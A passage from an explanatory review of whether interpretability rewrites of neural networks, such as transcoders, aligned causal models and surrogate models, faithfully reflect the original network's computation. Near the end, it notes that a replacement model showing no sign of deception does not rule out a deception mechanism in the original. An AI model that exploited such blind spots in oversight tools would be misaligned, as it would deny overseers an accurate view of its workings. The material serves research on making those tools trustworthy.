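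The bound also holds when researchers swap activations in both networks. But D and the margins must be measured on the kind of inputs the bound is meant to cover, so measuring them on familiar images guarantees nothing about unfamiliar ones. The bound is also of little use when the original network's top two answers are nearly tied.

Asiaee tested the replacements on small image classifiers, without further training and while swapping activations. With 75% of the units in the last hidden layer kept, the reduced network agreed with the original 85.8% of the time on a task with 10 classes and 62.8% on one with 100 classes. With 25% kept, agreement fell to 48.3% and 15.9%. In a small vision transformer, Asiaee removed units from one layer and then trained the network further. Every method, including choosing the units at random, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original's 84.62% accuracy,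 so accuracy after retraining did not distinguish good replacements from arbitrary ones.

### Restructuring that leaves the function unchanged

A rewrite could avoid the problem of new inputs by changing only how a network is divided into parts, not what it computes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such rewrites. For example, a 100 by 100 table of weights might equal the product of a 100 by 2 table and a 2 by 100 table. The two smaller tables give the same output for every input with 400 numbers instead of 10,000, and they make it clear that everything passes through just two values.

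A shorter description of a network is not always easier to understand, because each part of it might blend many concepts. Gauderis and colleagues therefore accept a restructuring only if it shortens the description of the network by at least as much as it lengthens the explanation of the parts. How hard a part is to explain depends on the reader, so they propose measuring the description's length with a code that favours forms people tend to find readable, such as sparse ones. They prove that compression then always gives a shorter explanation overall, provided that the code ranks networks in the same order as how hard they really are to explain. Checking that condition requires asking people.

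The theory applies to networks of any size, but Gauderis and colleagues leave turning it into a practical, automated method to future work. Large trained networks are unlikely to split up exactly in this way, so the theory lets the restructured network differ from the original by up to a chosen tolerance. Researchers may measure that difference only on selected data, such as natural text, and a network within the tolerance on that data can still behave differently from the original on other inputs.

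## Whether a rewrite computes in the same way

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as insertion sort and merge sort do. A transcoder can differ from the original network in this way within a single layer, even though it is trained to match the original layer by layer and not just at the end. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) notes that two sorting programs would probably have to be the same program if they held the same numbers in memory after every step, but gives a tiny example of a transcoder that computes a single step differently. Olah asks readers to treat the example like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

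### A unit that memorises one input

The original in this example is one layer that returns the absolute value of every number in a list, using two units for each number, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). Olah trained a transcoder with a sparsity penalty on random lists in which each entry is either zero or a number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the original's units.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The new transcoder had an extra unit that switched on for *p* and wrote all of *p* to the output. Its units for the first three numbers had also changed to stay off for *p*. The original network has no special response to *p*, so the extra unit does something the network doesn't.

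A small version with invented weights shows how this goes wrong. Its input is three numbers, all zero or above, so the correct output equals the input.

- Unit 1 = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂/2 − *x*₃/2), which adds to output 1
- Unit 2 = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁/2 − *x*₃/2), which adds to output 2
- Unit 3 = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁/2 − *x*₂/2), which adds to output 3
- Unit 4 = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), which adds to all three outputs

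| Input | Units 1 to 3 | Unit 4 | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

On (1, 1, 1), this version needs one active unit and the original needs three. If 5% of inputs are (1, 1, 1), memorising it saves an average of 0.1 active units per input. This version makes an error whenever exactly two of the numbers are nonzero, but if each is nonzero 5% of the time, that happens in only 0.7% of the random lists. The average error on familiar data would therefore stay small.

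Olah found that memorising units form only if the data contain a repeated input and training penalises active units. The product of the repetition and the penalty determines how strongly they form. Ordinary text repeats many passages, such as software licences, and a language model may well memorise some of them. A memorising unit in a transcoder would then match the model, so finding one does not show whether the model has memorised the passage too.

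### Matching how the output responds

At (1, 1, 1) the invented rewrite gives the right output but responds wrongly to small changes. If the first number rises to 1.1, the original gives (1.1, 1, 1) and the rewrite gives (1.2, 1.1, 1.1). The Jacobian at a point is a table of how fast each output number changes as each input number changes. The original's Jacobian at (1, 1, 1) has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output number depends only on the input number in the same position.

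In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum over the active units, each contributing the outer product of its output weights and its input weights. It therefore reflects which units are active and how they connect inputs to outputs, but ignores harmless differences such as the order of the units. Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, which is called Jacobian matching:

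‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖² = the sum of the squared differences between their entries

A layer that takes in and returns 2,000 numbers has a Jacobian with 4 million entries for every token, so computing this directly is far too expensive. Instead, Olah picks a random direction *v* and compares how the two layers respond to a small step in that direction:

‖J(original)*v* − J(transcoder)*v*‖²

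Suppose the entries of *v* are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If one row of differences between the Jacobians is (1, 2), it contributes (*v*₁ + 2*v*₂)² = *v*₁² + 4*v*₁*v*₂ + 4*v*₂². The middle term averages to 0 and the others to 1 and 4, so the total averages to 5, which is the sum of the squared differences, 1² + 2². Comparing the Jacobians' products with *v* therefore gives the right result on average.

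In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising unit, though the units for the first three numbers remained slightly wrong. However, training can also satisfy the penalty with units that have large weights and very negative constant terms. These units are barely active, so a penalty on the size of activations hardly affects them, but they change the Jacobian a lot. Olah reports that a tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active units, helps significantly.

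The other drawback is that a perfect match may be undesirable. If the original spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects its Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones left over from the other features. Matching the small ones would copy the effects of superposition into a transcoder that is supposed to remove them, so researchers would have to decide how close a match to aim for.

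Measurements on real transcoders suggest that much of their agreement with the original layers comes from copying neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports how closely the Jacobians of six public transcoders for Gemma 3 match those of the original layers. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler substitute that uses the layer's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for nearly all of the agreement. The remaining features alone scored only about 0.1, except in the last few layers.

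### Several steps turned into one

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many later layers, so the transcoder can also show the wrong number of steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 1 or −1, and the network computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*.

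- Layer 1: *e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)
- Layer 2: *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, *e* and *f* are both 0. The sum in layer 2 therefore counts the pairs that differ, and *i* is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in layer 2. Eight features in layer 1 acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. An attribution graph would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, missing the role of *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept both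 steps.

Intervening on *e* shows the difference. Suppose *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, so *e*, *g* and *i* are all 1. If we force *e* to 0, the sum in layer 2 falls to 1 and *i* becomes 0 in the original. In the rewrite, *i* is computed from features whose only inputs are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, so it stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty favours the shallow version because a feature that is already active can write to more layers while adding little to the penalty. If the penalty only counts active features, extra decoder patterns add nothing. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does depend on the size of the patterns, but it treats a feature's patterns for all layers as one long list. Four patterns of size 1 therefore have an overall size of √4 = 2, compared with a total of 4 for four separate features with one such pattern each.

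One remedy is to add up the pattern sizes layer by layer. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. A researcher who tried the first remedy on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

There is some evidence that the same thing happens in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders for separate layers, trained in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the influence built up steadily over all the layers.

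The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT License, a software licence with the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The separate transcoders showed one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of such verbs and to none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them down changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar push worked on an invented licence that Gemma could not have memorised. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that Gemma simply recalls the passage.

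Nobody knows how Gemma does this, so the separate transcoders could be the misleading ones. But the tests on new prompts favour them, because a purely memorised response would not carry over to an invented licence.

Some researchers replied that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers who built the Boolean network answered that two methods of multiplication can give the same product for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. If we only wanted the outputs, we could run the original network and would not need a circuit. People use circuits to predict what happens when part of a model changes, or to learn whether the model works out an answer or recalls it. The Boolean rewrite would mislead them on both.

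A lookup table can be accurate but still be a poor explanation, as researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread say of transcoders' accounts of addition. Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers in a geometric structure in which simple transformations can add them, and a list of memorised sums misses that structure. Covering all of a model's computation with lookup tables would probably take an astronomical number of features, so the researchers are developing a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at once, to replace feedforward layers. Olah treats needless complexity as a separate problem from mechanistic unfaithfulness, because it makes a network harder to understand, while an unfaithful account gives people false beliefs about it.

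### When the alignment does the work

Interchange interventions, which seem like the natural test of mechanistic faithfulness, require an alignment between the causal model's variables and parts of the network. A single unit in a trained network rarely represents a whole variable, so researchers usually search for the alignment. They apply a reversible function to a layer's activations, swap part of the result between two inputs, undo the function and run the rest of the network. They train the function to make the network's answers match the causal model's as often as possible.

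The test becomes meaningless if the function can be anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some reversible function will align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
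- The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The reason is that a flexible enough function can itself carry out the algorithm's computation. Because different inputs produce different activations, the function can recode the activations as the value of the variable and a label for everything else about the input. Swapping the variable's value between inputs 3 and 7 produces a pair such as "value from input 7, label of input 3". If no real input produces that pair, the function can turn it back into any activations, including ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

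Sutter and colleagues also found such functions in practice. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and an algorithm that first records whether the giver is the person named first or second. When the function was a reversible neural network, the alignment reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Random weights contain no knowledge of people or gifts, so the alignment must have supplied the solution. The alignment also worked well for trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

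Linear functions gave more sensible results on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Their accuracy rose roughly with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. But using only linear functions assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that networks do not always do so. If a linear search fails, the variable may be absent or stored in some other way. Nonlinear functions could find it in the second case, but they may also succeed when the result means nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complex the functions should be, and suggest deciding case by case.

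A useful check is to train the alignment on some inputs and test it on others. Accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the alignment functions had memorised the names. They did generalise to other new sentences, though, so the check depends on choosing test inputs that differ from the training inputs in the right way.

The theorem does not apply when researchers fix the alignment in advance, because they then have no alignment function to train. Under a fixed alignment, for example, Geiger and colleagues' "and" network failed some interventions although all its ordinary answers were correct. A high score under a fixed alignment is therefore evidence about the network, but a low score is weaker evidence because the variable may be elsewhere in the network. Transcoders are a middle course. Their features are trained to reproduce a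 layer's output rather than to make interventions succeed, so researchers have the alignment before they test it.

### Directions that the network never connects

Restricting the search to linear functions still doesn't guarantee a true match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an alignment can join two directions that the network itself never connects, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that changes the output.

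Suppose a language model's activations include one value for the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another that determines the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above. The verb value is −0.5 for both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". Now suppose the alignment uses the diagonal direction halfway between the two values' axes. The woman's position along the diagonal is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 higher than the man's, so swapping her position into the man's sentence adds 1.41 along the diagonal, which raises both values by 1. The man's verb value goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model continues with "are". The test suggests that the model makes verbs plural for women, although gender has no influence on its verbs.

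The researchers produced this effect in Pythia 1B with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to two coordinates. They proved that suitable linear functions always exist when the two directions separate the inputs and the outputs clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The other example is a plausible rule, which is more likely to mislead people than an absurd one about gender. One hypothesis, from an existing benchmark, is that language models add two-digit numbers by recording whether the last digits carry a 1. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation with the two-coordinate adjustment worked well.

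Removing those two coordinates, however, only reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The alignment could control the answer through these coordinates, but the model didn't need them to add. The researchers call this strong evidence rather than proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The researchers also moved the model's activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects could line up with the direction that changes the verb. In the two spurious cases, the directions were at right angles. Passing interchange interventions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match, and tests of this kind are also needed. The researchers suspect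 that sparse autoencoders could also merge two such directions into one feature, but have not tested this.

### Measuring how much two models share

Most companies reveal at most a few output probabilities from their language models, so outside researchers often study open models instead. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, examine when what they learn from one model holds for another. They call the open model a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to imitate the other. They ask both models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compare them at three levels:

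- Prediction fidelity is the agreement between the models' log-odds, meaning the log of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no".
- Attribution fidelity is the agreement between the changes in log-odds when one sentence of the prompt is deleted.
- Mechanistic fidelity is the agreement between the models' internal responses to the same deletions, which researchers can measure only if both models are open.

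They measure agreement with *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other model's numbers explains. The attributions split into internal quantities in a simple way. If deleting a sentence moves the final activations by Δ*z*, and *v* is the direction that favours "yes" over "no", then

change in log-odds = ‖Δ*z*‖ × ‖*v*‖ × cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

Two models can therefore both react strongly to a deletion but disagree about its effect. If ‖Δ*z*‖ is 10 and ‖*v*‖ is 1 in both, a cosine of 0.3 in one model gives a change of 3, and a cosine of −0.1 in the other gives a change of −1. Such disagreement was common. The table shows the median agreement between pairs of open models.

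| What the researchers compared | Median *r*² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.650 |
| Change in log-odds after a deletion | 0.399 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change relative to *v* | 0.201 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |

Across all eleven models, including closed ones, median fidelity was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity was 0.168. Attention patterns agreed most closely, but they explained almost none of the variation in which deletions mattered (an *r*² of about 0.002), so similar attention is poor evidence that two models work alike.

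The gap between predictions and attributions comes partly from pooling questions whose answer is "yes" with those whose answer is "no". Two models that usually answer correctly will agree on their log-odds across the pooled questions because the correct answers differ. Among the "yes" questions, the medians were 0.498 and 0.428, and among the "no" questions they were 0.407 and 0.429. The more robust finding is that agreement on deletions is moderate at best.

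A surrogate may also be trustworthy for some inputs and not for others, which an average over all inputs does not show, and researchers can sometimes identify the good cases in advance. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where Qwen relied heavily on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. However, the method compares how models respond to changes in the input, so it cannot show that two models use the same circuit.

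Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect whether networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not change its algorithm. They then measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. If the two original networks use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they share an algorithm, this should happen only about half the time.

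The score is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

where *n* is the number of rounds, each with one comparison for each network, and *s* is the number of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant. If that always happens, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0. If it happens half the time, *s*/*n* is 1 and congruity is 1.

They tested the score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each with Gupta and colleagues' training method. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore also reflects how closely related two algorithms are, which is useful for borderline cases such as the Clock and Pizza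 networks.

Congruity on sentences about who receives a gift was high within the GPT-2 family (0.73) and within the Pythia family (0.92) but averaged 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Sun and Toneva suggest studying a small model in place of a large one when the two have high congruity, and one could use the same score to compare a rewrite with its original. Researchers must first find the circuit in each network to know which parts they may change, and an error in finding it would produce variants with a different algorithm.

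### Does a replacement model explain only itself?

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation drawn from a replacement model primarily explains that model. They compare the replacement to a laboratory animal standing in for another species. Biologists have long debated when findings in one species justify conclusions about another, but interpretability researchers seldom test whether the replacement is as similar to the original as they assume. If researchers judge transcoders by their outputs, two transcoders with the same outputs count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original model.

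Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. They point out that it matters for safety because researchers who find no signs of deception in a replacement model cannot conclude that the original lacks a mechanism for it.

The usual reply is that researchers test these explanations on the original network, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped the Texas and California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear in it. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests are partly independent of the replacement, but note that the features the researchers changed still came from the transcoder. The work on parasite features makes this reservation more concrete, because a direction can control an answer that the network normally computes in another way. Such tests also don't help in the deception example,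 since a replacement model without the mechanism gives researchers no hypothesis to test.

Barez and colleagues suggest treating the replacement model as a causal model of the original, with its features as the variables. Researchers could use interchange interventions both to test how well the two models match and to train replacement models that match better. They also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how far their internal computations can differ when the reconstruction error is small.

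Causal proxy models already train a surrogate to give the same answers as the original after matching changes, although only the surrogate's activations are swapped. *CAuSE* (2025) applies interchange intervention training to a student network and claims that this makes the student mirror the teacher's internal decision process, not just its outputs. This claim is too strong in general, because the training covers only the parts of the networks that researchers have matched.

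Work on a larger scale suggests that some such objective is necessary. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gave a base language model sparse add-ons so that it would imitate a version trained to reason. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens, and the add-ons reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. The paper also tested mixtures in which some layers came from the imitation and the rest from the reasoning model. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the imitation's activations still closely matched the reasoning model's, but the mixtures' predictions were much further from the reasoning model's. A small reconstruction error at each layer was therefore not enough to make the layers interchangeable.

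Training for causal agreement brings back the problem of flexible alignments. If the same objective trains both the surrogate and the alignment, which is the function that translates between the two networks, the alignment can produce the agreement while the surrogate learns little about the original's mechanism. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the alignment before training, or by using a simple one and testing it on interventions held out from training.
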